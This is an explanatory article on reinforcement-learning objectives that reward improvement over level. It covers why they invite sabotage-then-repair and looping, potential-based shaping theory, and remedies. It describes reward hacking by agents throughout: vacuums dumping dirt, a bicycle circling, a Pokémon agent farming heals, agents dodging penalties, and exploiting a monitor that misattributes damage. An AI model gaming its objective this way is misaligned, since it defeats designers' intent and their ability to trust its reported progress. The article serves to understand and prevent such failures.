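# Rewarding improvement instead of level: how such objectives fail, and when they do not

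## What it means to reward improvement

An improvement objective rewards an agent for how much better things have become, while a level objective rewards it for how good they are. Engineers use improvement objectives to train robots and language models, to divide credit within a team, and to keep machines from disturbing their surroundings. An agent rewarded for repairing things may have a reason to break them first. Whether it does depends on details of the objective that are easy to overlook.

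### Agents, rewards and returns

The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) is the standard textbook. The agent is whatever makes the choices, such as the program that steers a robot. At each time step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The action leads to a new state and to a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities, and training adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to high reward more likely.

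For a language model, the state is text. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on simulated household chores, online shopping and puzzle games, and defines the state as all the observations and actions so far.

Training aims at the return, which adds up the rewards of a whole attempt at the task (an episode). Most formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each later reward once per time step:

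return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the return, whereas with γ = 1 it adds 10 at any step. Because a return combines rewards from many steps, the training method also needs a rule for credit assignment, which means deciding which earlier actions a given reward should reinforce.

### The vacuum cleaner that makes its own work

The best-known example of an improvement objective going wrong comes from a footnote in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook on artificial intelligence. A plausible way to score a vacuum-cleaning agent is by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. Russell and Norvig warn that a clever agent could score well by bringing in dirt at the start of every day and then removing it.

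Later editions moved the warning into the main text and changed the agent's trick. In the third edition's *Intelligent Agents* chapter, the agent cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor, cleans it up again, and so on. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* keeps that wording. Both editions suggest rewarding a clean floor instead, for example with one point per clean square at each time step.

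In an invented example, a floor has five dirty squares, and in one minute a robot can either clean one square or tip all the dirt back out. A robot that only cleans finishes in five minutes and then stops, so over an hour it collects 5 loads of dirt. A robot that dumps the dirt whenever the floor is clean repeats a six-minute cycle ten times and collects 50, so a reward for dirt collected ranks it higher. A level objective that awards one point per clean square at the end of each minute reverses the ranking. The robot that only cleans gets 15 points while it works and 5 a minute for the remaining 55 minutes, 290 in all, while the dumping robot gets 15 points per cycle, or 150 in all.

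Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) make the same point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* about an office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for cleaning messes, "it may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". They class this as reward hacking, which means scoring well on the formal objective in a way that defeats the designer's intent. An example in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) is a vacuum cleaner that punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt for ever.

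All of these are thought experiments, and none describes a real machine doing it. The trick also needs an action that many agents lack. In the textbook's two-square vacuum world, the robot can move left, move right or suck, but it can't dump anything. Sutton and Barto's recycling robot has a similar reward, the number of cans it collects, but it can't put a can back. It can only search, wait for someone to bring it a can, or go and recharge.

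The way the score counts dirt matters too. *The Vacuum World*, a program that accompanies the textbook, awards 100 points for each piece of dirt the robot is holding and takes off one point per step. A robot that tipped out its bag would lose the points for that dirt. Picking it up again would at best restore them, and the robot would lose a point for each step in between. Collecting fresh dirt brought in from outside, as in the 1995 footnote, would still earn points.

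Level objectives are not safe by default either. Amodei and colleagues also imagine a robot that is rewarded for seeing no messes, and it can earn that reward by closing its eyes.

### The general form

Nearly all the objectives at issue fit one formula:

reward = g(level now − baseline)

The level measures how good the present state is, and the baseline is the value it is compared with. The function g converts the difference between them into a reward. The simplest g returns the difference unchanged, so a fall of 0.2 is penalized exactly as much as a rise of 0.2 is rewarded.

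Other choices of g discard some information about the difference. Zhang and colleagues turn every negative difference into zero, so the agent is never penalized for falling short. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022), in which a teacher program guides the training of another program, describes a version that keeps only the sign, giving +1 when the learner's performance rises and −1 when it drops. *Be Considerate* (2021) counts only losses. To keep an agent from harming others, it lowers the agent's reward when their prospects fall below what they were at the start, and adds nothing when those prospects improve. The textbook's dirt-collected score also fits the formula: the level is minus the dirt on the floor, the baseline is the level one step earlier, and g ignores every fall.

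Six kinds of baseline are in use. The table uses made-up values to show how much the choice matters for an agent whose level is now 0.6.

| Baseline | Its value | Level now − baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The previous step | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| The start | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| The best so far | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| The agent's own past average | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| A reference solution | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| What would have happened had the agent done nothing | 0.3 | +0.3 |

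The natural first choice is to measure improvement from the previous step. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) let language models consult one another over several rounds and consider rewarding each for the change in its score since the previous round. They point out that an agent that keeps a right answer would then get no reward, so they average the change with the level. On a question scored 0 or 1, the reward is then 1 for correcting a wrong answer, ½ for keeping a right one, 0 for keeping a wrong one, and −½ for replacing a right one with a wrong one.

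*Be Considerate* uses the start as its baseline, while *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the best result so far. *COBALT* trains models to revise computer programs, and part of the reward is a tenth of the gap between the new program's pass rate on a set of tests and the best earlier pass rate in the same exchange. The gap can be negative, so if the best earlier program passed 70% of the tests and the new one passes 60%, this part of the reward is −0.01.

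An agent's own past average is a similar baseline, but it can fall as well as rise. *SPADE* (2026), in which one model designs practice tasks for another, tested a reward based on how far the solver's success on a task departed from its recent average for that skill. This comparison was uninformative until the solver had built up a history. And because this g ignored the sign of the difference, the reward gave similar ratings to tasks the solver had mastered and tasks it had no hope of solving. Zhang and colleagues combine the two ideas by setting each task's baseline to the highest average success rate the agent has reached in any earlier batch of attempts.

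*Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) subtracts a running average of earlier rewards before updating its model. It also calls this average a baseline, but subtracting it does not turn a level objective into an improvement objective. The agent's current choice does not affect the average, so the subtraction lowers every option's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. This kind of baseline, called a training baseline, makes learning less noisy.

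Reference solutions are mostly used for scoring. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) scores each result by where it falls between two references, random play and optimal play. If random play earns 20 on a task and optimal play earns 120, an agent that earns 70 scores 0.5.

The do-nothing baseline isolates what the agent itself changed. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) applies it to eight simulated firefighting units. After each step, the simulator replays that step with the same random events but without one unit's firefighting, and the unit's reward is how much more burns in the replay. This is a difference reward, which is the team's reward minus what it would have been had that agent not acted.

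### Why designers want them

Rewarding improvement is appealing partly because improvement can be easier to measure than level. Russell and Norvig concede that measuring how clean a floor is takes more work than weighing the dirt removed from it. Sometimes improvement is also the goal itself. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose ways of developing other models and rewards it for the experimental gain that a second model predicts, with occasional real experiments to keep the predictions accurate.

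The most common reason to reward improvement, though, is that success is rare. An agent that is rewarded only at the end of a long task, and nearly always fails, has little to learn from. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that finds the right item but never completes the purchase. A reward for success alone scores this attempt the same as one that achieved nothing, while a reward for each bit of progress distinguishes the two. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose agent makes a series of edits to a geometric summary of data, gives the same argument for rewarding the agent after every edit instead of only after the last.

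Improvement objectives can also push an agent to explore. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the baseline never goes down, so once the agent succeeds regularly at a task, a partial success no longer earns the extra reward. The system beat a standard training method on all four of their benchmarks, including the puzzle games MineSweeper (by 8.9%) and Sokoban (by 27.1%). These results are encouraging, but the system also records lessons from past attempts and looks them up later, so the gains can't all be attributed to the reward.

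There is also evidence against rewarding improvement. *Seeing is Improving* (2026) trained models to refine a text layout over several rounds, using either an elaborate reward that included gains over the best earlier round or a simple reward for the outcome. The simple reward worked better. The elaborate one quickly widened the gap between the first and last rounds but then stalled, possibly because it held back learning in the first round.

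Rewarding level can be unfair when starting points differ. An agent that begins an easy task at 0.9 and stays there has achieved less than one that raises its score on a hard task from 0.1 to 0.4, yet a level objective gives the first agent more than twice the reward. Subtracting the starting score partly corrects this. *Reinforcement Teaching* notes that a good classifier is much harder to improve than a poor one, but a plain difference rewards equal gains equally. The paper therefore considers a curved scale that gives more reward for gains near the top.

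Finally, a designer may want to reward an agent only for what it caused. When a whole team shares one reward, an agent receives the same amount whether its action was useful, redundant or useless. In Moghaddasi's experiments, units trained with a shared reward ended with a burn score of 26.6% (burning time averaged over the map, so lower is better). Units trained with difference rewards and the same learning algorithm scored 20.9%, and they did better in all eight pairs of runs. Giving each unit its own reward was not enough to get this result, because units rewarded for treating cells in or next to the fire, whether or not that prevented any burning, also did worse than those with difference rewards in all eight comparisons.

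Amodei and colleagues describe the same problem in penalties for side effects. A robot penalized for every departure from the starting state will resist changes caused by nature or other people. Comparing the world with what would have happened under a passive robot is meant to avoid penalizing the robot for those changes.

### Three ways to cheat

An agent rewarded for improvement can increase its reward without making anything better than it would otherwise have been. The methods for doing this fall into three types, which need different defences.

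Sabotage-then-repair means making the measured thing worse to collect the reward for restoring it. A piano tuner whose fee depends on how much better the piano sounds could slacken a few strings while the owner is out of the room. The vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt and the one that carries it in from outside are also examples.

An agent manufactures a setback when it seeks out or arranges a situation in which it performs poorly, without damaging anything, so that getting out of it counts as progress. For example, a child who gets pocket money for every new tune might take up a different instrument each month, because the first easy tunes come fastest, and never learn to play one well.

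In baseline manipulation, the agent makes the baseline worse without changing the result. For example, the seller of a slimming course might photograph clients slouching in bad light for the "before" picture. The "after" picture then looks better by comparison, although the clients have lost no more weight.

The dumping robot got its 50 loads because its score rose each time it picked the dirt up and did not fall when it tipped the dirt out. If tipping the dirt out had lowered the score by the same amount, the round trip would have gained nothing. Any objective of the form above can be checked the same way, by asking whether an agent that makes things worse loses as much as it will later gain by putting them right. The answer can depend on g, on the discount factor, or on whether the agent can reach the baseline.

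## When gains and losses cancel

The easiest improvement objective to check is one that rewards the change since the previous step and counts falls as fully as rises. Let Φ(s) be the level of state s. Researchers call Φ a potential function, meaning that it gives each state a number, the designer's estimate of how good that state is. Over three steps the agent receives

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

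When the changes in level are added up, each level between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this telescoping, and it works for any number of steps. Without discounting, the agent's total reward is the final level minus the initial level, regardless of the levels in between.

Suppose a machine runs at level 10. An agent that breaks it, dropping it to 0, and then repairs it back to 10 receives −10 and then +10. Its total is 0, the same as if it had left the machine alone. The dumping robot's round trips would also earn nothing.

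### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Discounting upsets this balance. A repair comes later than the damage, so γ shrinks the gain more than the loss. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of difference that cancels exactly even so. Their subject was reward shaping, in which a designer adds an extra reward F to a task's own reward to speed up learning. The danger is that the agent learns to pursue the extra reward at the expense of the task. They proved that a designer can safely add

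F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state the agent leaves and s′ the state it reaches. However poor the designer's choice of Φ, the optimal policies with the extra reward are the same as those without it.

To see why, write out the extra rewards with their discounts:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step, multiplied by γ: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step, multiplied by γ²: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels between the first two lines, and γ²Φ(s₂) between the second and third. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows. The other term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking does not change. The terms cancel along every possible sequence of states, so this holds even when the environment is random.

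Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show that the same result holds for each single choice. Let Q(s, a) be the return an agent expects from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. With the extra reward, this becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so the best action does not change. The subtraction also holds for policies that are not optimal, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

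The second half of the theorem covers extra rewards that lack the potential-based form. For any such reward, there is some environment and some task reward for which it makes a wrong policy look best, but it doesn't necessarily do harm in every environment. For example, suppose two buttons lead to the same next state, and the left one earns 1 point while the right one earns 0. A bonus of 5 for pressing only the left button can't be a difference of potentials, because both buttons connect the same two states. The bonus is harmless here, but it would make the worse choice look better if the right button earned the point instead.

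A designer who knows the environment has more freedom than the theorem suggests. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given environment. The set includes any change that keeps the same set of best actions in each state. A designer has to use potentials only to guarantee that optimal policies are preserved without knowing the environment.

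### Breaking and repairing with a discount

The table shows the machine taking two steps with γ = 0.9, first under the potential-based form and then under the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

| Reward and levels | First reward | Second reward | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based: 10, 0, 10 | −10 | 9 | −10 + 8.1 = −1.9 |
| Potential-based: 10, 10, 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 |
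| Plain difference: 10, 0, 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 + 9 = −1 |
| Plain difference: 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With discounting, the agent cannot earn more by breaking and repairing the machine than by leaving it alone. Under the potential-based form, both earn exactly the same. Under the plain difference, breaking and repairing it earns 1 less, because the gain comes a step after the loss and is discounted more.

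The plain difference has another drawback. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split the potential-based reward into plain progress and a remainder. Rearranged, their identity is

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

In an unending task the discounted sum of the bracketed part is −Φ(s₀), so the discounted sum of plain differences is

Σγᵗ[Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)Σγᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁)

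The agent can't affect the first term. The second is a level objective, which with γ = 0.9 gives a reward equal to a tenth of the current level at every step. An agent that maximizes discounted improvement therefore behaves exactly like one that maximizes discounted level. If the task stops, the formula still holds as long as we count the final level as if it lasted forever.

Adding plain differences to a task's reward therefore adds a second goal, which can override the first. Suppose a robot can stay at a workbench where Φ = 0 and earn 1 point a step from the task, or move to one where Φ = 10 and earn 0.5. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 10 points and moving is worth 5. Plain differences add 10 points for the move, which raises its value to 15 and reverses the choice. The potential-based reward adds 9 points on arrival and then −1 at each later step. The discounted sum of those losses is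 also 9, so moving is still worth 5. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) also notes that plain differences lack the guarantee in discounted tasks.

The steady loss at a high level means the potential-based form can penalize improvement. With γ = 0.9, a rise from 10 to 11 earns 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that when potentials are positive, any rise smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ earns a negative reward. When potentials are negative, a small enough fall earns a positive reward. These errors cancel over a whole attempt, but they can mislead an agent that is still learning.

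### What the cancelling leaves out

A potential-based reward can only supplement another objective, because if it is the only reward in an unending task, every policy has the same return, −Φ(s₀). A cleaning robot trained only on it would have no reason to clean. It would gain reward by cleaning the floor, then lose the same amount, after discounting, while the floor stayed clean.

Undiscounted plain differences give the agent an objective, but it depends only on the first and last levels. For example, a heating controller rewarded for the change in a house's comfort from October to April gets the same reward whether it keeps the house warm all winter or lets it go cold in October and warms it again on the last day of April. Cancelling removes the reward for sabotage but doesn't penalize it, so a small advantage from elsewhere, such as saved fuel, is enough to make sabotage the better choice.

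Discounting adds a penalty for temporary damage, and the penalty grows with the time the damage lasts. If the level falls from 10 to 0 at the first step and recovers k steps later, the discounted sum of the plain differences is −10(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.9, the agent loses 1 point for one step of damage and 4.1 for five. With γ = 0.99, it loses only 0.1 and 0.49. A designer who picks a discount factor near 1 to make the agent plan ahead therefore also makes the penalty for temporary damage smaller.

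### Where an attempt ends

In a task that ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish, and it can depend on what the agent did. Grześ gives an example with two goals. Reaching the first gives no task reward, but its potential is 1,000. Reaching the second gives a task reward of 100, and its potential is 10. From a state with potential 0, the combined rewards are 1,000γ for the first goal and 100 + 10γ for the second. With γ = 0.9 these are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the goal with no task reward. It makes the same choice for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

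Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt stops. On the last step, the agent then loses everything it had collected for climbing to a high potential. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in attempts that don't end there. Grześ applies the rule to time limits too, as do Müller and Kudenko. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential when time runs out and accept a small error. With their limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

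This rule is right for shaping, but it would defeat an objective that rewards improvement. Without discounting, the leftover Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is the improvement itself. Setting Φ(s_T) to zero would give every attempt the same total, whether the agent had improved or not.

Even with the rule in place, the theorem covers only which policies are optimal, not how an agent learns them. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial value estimates have Φ added. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good, and a bad guess can slow learning.

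Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the effect on simulated agents that had to cross a small grid through a single gap in a line of lava. The potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and Grześ's rule also set it to 0 in the lava. Halfway across, a step into the lava therefore earned an extra 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12 when the potential used straight-line distance. Dying was still never the best policy, because the extra rewards added up to the same total whether an attempt ended in the lava or at the goal. But in the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of attempts with the straight-line potential ended in the lava, against 23% without shaping.

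A potential based on the shortest safe route did much better. Its success rate averaged 84% over the whole of training, against 56% without shaping and 45% with straight-line distance. The advantage over no shaping was barely significant, although it was clearer when the agents had a narrower view. But on an easier map without lava, three of ten narrow-view agents with the shortest-route potential never learned the task, while every agent without shaping learned it. All these potentials satisfy the theorem apart from the small time-limit error, so the theorem is little help in choosing between them.

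### Potentials that change

Many designers revise the potential during training. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) pointed out that earlier proofs assumed a state's potential never changes, and extended the guarantee to changing potentials by using the reward γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s). The potential used when the agent arrives in a state is then the same one used when it leaves, so the two terms still cancel.

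When the potential changes over time, using one version of it for both terms of a step stops gains and losses from cancelling. Suppose a state's potential is 10 when the agent arrives and the designer lowers it to 4 before the agent leaves. The agent gains 10 for arriving and loses 4 for leaving. Both are discounted equally, so it keeps the difference of 6. An agent that can influence the revisions can earn reward this way without improving anything.

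*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the 2012 result to keep improving its potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma is more cautious in the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), accepting the guarantee when the potential depends only on time. If the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates or policy, the guarantee applies at most to the learner and environment taken together, not to the original task.

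Bahrpeyma also warns about replay, a common method in which a learner stores past steps and trains on them again. If the program updates the potential of the state a step leads to but keeps the old potential for the state it started from, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both restores the potential-based form, but the learner then faces a slightly different problem after every update.

### Potentials that depend on the action

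A potential can also depend on the action, so the reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The sum still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first choice. If the potential is 5 for going left and 0 for going right, going left loses 5 points relative to going right. To choose correctly, the agent has to add each action's potential back to its estimated value before comparing them.

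Some extra rewards depend on the action and are not differences. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers adding a model's log-probability for each chosen action to the reward while training a language model. These terms don't cancel, and the paper proves that they may change the optimal policy.

One proposed way round the problem was to turn any such advice into a potential. The agent reverses the sign of the advice and learns a second value function from it to serve as the potential, as described in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The method's inventors believed that it preserved the optimal policy, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work showed it can change that policy.

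Forbes and colleagues also found a practical limit to cancelling. They tested several methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for exploring. One earlier method preserves the optimal policies by subtracting all the bonuses at the last step. That step is heavily discounted, so with γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step requires a final penalty of about 23,000. Agents trained with this method never scored a point.

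Their own method does not require the bonuses to cancel. It estimates the returns from the game and from the bonus separately, and changes the bonus only where the bonus would alter which actions look better than the agent's current policy. The proof assumes that training never settles on a policy that a change to one action would clearly improve. In the experiments, every version beat the earlier methods that preserve optimal policies, and one also beat the uncorrected bonus. This is good evidence that designers do not always need the bonuses to cancel exactly.

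### What breaks the cancelling

Telescoping works because each intermediate level enters the same agent's total twice, with opposite signs and equal weight. It can fail in five ways:

- The objective ignores losses, which is how a simulated bicycle came to ride in circles.
- The objective weights gains and losses differently, or the training method credits them to different actions.
- The two levels measure unlike things, such as scores on a hard test before training and an easy one after it.
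- The agent can move the baseline without paying for the change.
- Somebody else bears the loss, as when a glazier breaks a neighbour's window and charges for the repair.

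## Rewards that count gains but not losses

Suppose an agent stands at the start of a corridor ten steps long. It earns 1 point for each step forward, steps back are free, and γ = 0.99. If it walks straight to the end, its ten points are worth about 9.6 after discounting. If it steps forward and back for ever, it earns a point on every other step:

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50.3

The designer can add a reward for reaching the end, but it has to be large. It arrives on the tenth step, so discounting reduces it by about 9%, and it must exceed about 44.5 for the walk to have a higher return than the loop.

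Even 44.5 isn't enough, because the agent has a better loop. It can walk nine steps, collect a point for each, and then go back and forth just short of the end. This is worth 54.1, so the agent will take the last step only if the final reward exceeds about 48.7. In general the threshold is γ/(1 − γ²) − 1, which is 3.7 for γ = 0.9 and about 499 for γ = 0.999. A higher discount factor, which usually helps an agent pursue a distant goal, makes looping more attractive here.

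| What the agent does | Steps back are free | Steps back cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the end | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Steps forward and back at the start | 50.3 | 0.5 |
| Walks nine steps, then steps back and forward | 54.1 | 8.2 |

Subtracting 1 point for each step back makes walking to the end the best of the three, even with no reward for arriving. A smaller penalty may not be enough. If each step back loses half a point, the loop at the start is still worth 25.4.

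Without discounting, no reward at the end is large enough to make finishing better than going back and forth indefinitely. Klassen's slides show a bicycle on a short chain of states, where each step loses 1, a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, and the last step earns 100. The direct route earns 106. A round trip between two neighbouring states earns 2 on the way out and loses 1 on the way back, so after 107 round trips the bicycle has earned more than it would on the direct route, and its total grows with each further trip. If a step back also takes away the bonus of 3, each round trip loses 2.

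### A bicycle, a ball and a pole

Klassen's chain simplifies a real experiment. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and Randløv and Alstrøm concluded that their reward had encouraged this behaviour.

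When the goal is far away, a circle with a radius of 50 metres brings the bicycle about 100 metres closer on one half of each lap and takes it the same distance further away on the other half. A reward proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for distance lost, would count the same 100 metres on every lap.

Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their bicycle to the goal. Some later benchmarks were designed from the start to penalize movement away from the goal. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* tasks, for example, reward a simulated robot at each step with a constant times the decrease in its distance to the goal, so this reward is negative when the distance grows.

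*Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a list from an online forum, describes another well-known case, in which David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer-playing robot for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The robot stayed next to the ball and "vibrated", touching it as often as it could. Each new contact earned a reward, and losing contact carried no penalty. The evidence for this case is thinner, because the story comes from a personal communication to Stuart Russell and there are no published measurements to check. Ng and colleagues traced well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to extra rewards that are not differences of potentials.

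Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the bicycle's problem in a grid experiment in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Their agent started in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid and had to reach the bottom right, with a bonus of 1 for every move right or down and a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The shortest route earns a little over 30 points in bonuses, while moving back and forth in a loop earns 50.3. Over 50 runs of 100 attempts each, the agents with this bonus got worse as training went on, because they learned to loop instead of going to the goal. The bonus depended only on the chosen action, so if the walls stopped the agent, it could also have earned a point a step by pushing against the right or bottom wall.

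Their second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a bonus of 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. A perfectly upright pole never earns this bonus, so the best policy for the combined reward lets the pole lean and then corrects it, which is sabotage-then-repair on a very small scale. The bonus did much less harm here than in the grid, because leaning and correcting indefinitely still accomplishes the task of keeping the pole up.

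### Healing in Pokémon Red

The clearest evidence that an agent will seek out damage comes from *Pokémon Red* (1996), a role-playing video game in which the player trains creatures to fight and their health falls in battle. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) rewarded an agent whenever its creatures regained health but did not penalize it when they lost health. Restoring one creature from almost no health to full health earned nearly 2.5 points, compared with 2 for winning an important battle or completing a step of the story.

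The agent's behaviour depended on which creature it started with. When it started with Bulbasaur, it stayed in a cave and fought wild bats called Zubats. The bats and Bulbasaur each restored their own health by draining the other's, so the battles rarely ended and the agent kept earning the healing reward. Just before Bulbasaur collapsed, the agent took it to a healing centre and collected another reward.

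These agents healed about 399 times per attempt, compared with 13 for agents that started with a creature called Squirtle and 23 for skilled human players. About 94% of their attempts reached the cave, but none reached Cerulean City on the other side. When Pleines and colleagues removed the healing reward, 26% of attempts reached the city. Each figure comes from only five training runs, and the 26% varied a good deal between them, but the researchers did observe the healing loop itself. Agents in three other versions of the experiment sometimes found a similar routine near the start of the game, fighting wild creatures and going home to be healed by the player's mother.

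Deleting the reward only partly fixed the problem. Without it, agents that started with Squirtle reached Cerulean City slightly more often (91% against 85%), but beat the city's main opponent in only 7% of attempts, down from 27%. They almost stopped visiting healing centres. After a total defeat, the game sends the player back to the last centre visited, or home if there was none, so these agents had to retrace the whole route.

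Other researchers do penalize lost health. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) trains agents for Pokémon battles with a small reward for health gained minus health lost, relative to the opponent, and a much larger one for winning. The paper gives no measurement, but reports an impression from watching play that its agents still tended to prolong losing battles with healing moves. One possible reason is that later rewards and penalties are discounted, so an agent gains slightly by healing now and taking the damage a turn later, and once the battle is lost it has little other reward to gain.

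A failure to count losses also seems to have played a part in a boat-racing game. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* describes how the boat learned to earn points by looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire and never finishing the race. Any penalty for catching fire was evidently smaller than the reward for the laps.

A loop in an agent's behavior does not by itself prove that its reward ignores losses. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, describe *Pokémon Red* agents that get stuck repeating actions or opening menus. Weak training could produce such behavior with any reward, and their system has separate mechanisms for breaking these loops.

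### Losses that escape the count

An objective that penalizes losses can still fail to count them. Peter Whidden penalized his *Pokémon Red* agent, known from a 2023 video, for losing battles. The agent learned to avoid the penalty by not pressing the button that continues the game after a defeat.

Some losses happen outside the measurement period. Suppose a warehouse pays its night crew for how much tidier the building gets from the start of a shift to the end. If the crew makes a mess after the last reading and clears it up the next night, it earns the same bonus every night and the warehouse never improves. Comparing each night's last reading with the previous night's would count the mess as well as the cleanup.

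Discounting can also hide a late loss. When Pleines and colleagues let the agent choose its first creature, it consistently took Charmander, which was one button press closer than Squirtle, although Squirtle was better against the first major opponent. That battle came more than 3,000 steps later. With their discount factor of 0.997, a loss 3,000 steps away counts for about one eight-thousandth of its size.

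Other losses go uncounted because something else gets the blame. Suppose an agent breaks a machine that runs at level 10 and repairs it one step later. A monitor decides who caused the damage, and it wrongly blames the weather for a share p of what the agent breaks. On average the agent earns

−10(1 − p) + 10γ = 10(p − (1 − γ))

This is positive whenever p exceeds 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, breaking and repairing yields a net gain if the monitor is wrong 2% of the time.

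A reset can let a loss go uncounted. For example, a trapdoor on the ninth step of the corridor might drop the agent back to the start in one move. If the designer deducts 1 point for each step back but forgets to deduct any for the fall, the agent earns nine points in every ten moves, worth about 90 in all, and the deduction for ordinary steps back no longer protects the objective. Similarly, agents playing the Atari game *Road Runner* learned to lose a life at a moment that sent them back to part of the first level, where they could earn more points than on the second.

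### Payments out of proportion

Even when an objective records every loss, the agent can gain by causing a loss and then reversing it if the reward is not proportional to the change. Suppose a reward squares each change and keeps its sign, so a rise of 3 gives 9 points and a fall of 3 gives −9. If the agent lets a machine's condition fall from 10 to 0 in steps of 1, it loses 10 points. It then gets 100 points for restoring the machine to 10 in a single repair. With γ = 0.99, its total discounted reward is still 80.9.

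Taking the square root of each change has the opposite weakness. A sudden fall of 10 loses about 3.2 points, while ten repairs of 1 earn 10. The sign-only reward described in *Reinforcement Teaching* can be exploited in the same way, since one crash loses 1 point and ten small recoveries earn 10. Ignoring small changes as noise is also risky. If changes below half a point don't count, twenty falls of 0.4 lose nothing and one repair of 8 earns 8.

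Gains and losses cancel on every route only if a change of a + b brings the same total reward as a change of a followed by a change of b. Among continuous reward rules, only those that set the reward to a constant multiple of the change do this.

A designer who wants to reward difficult gains more can instead measure the level on a nonlinear scale and reward the change on that scale. If the scale squares the level, a fall from 10 to 0 subtracts 100 in total, however many stages it takes, and the repair adds 100. Pleines and colleagues use a nonlinear scale for their creatures' experience levels, though for a different purpose. Above a combined total of 22, each further level counts a quarter as much, which discourages the agent from fighting easy battles forever.

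### Paying only for a new best

The main remedy that leaves losses free is a best-so-far reward:

reward = max(0, level now − best level so far)

Without discounting, the rewards add up to the highest level reached minus the starting level, no matter how often the agent goes back and forth. In the corridor, the loop at the start now earns 1 point and nothing afterwards. Walking nine steps and then looping earns 8.6, and walking to the end earns 9.6.

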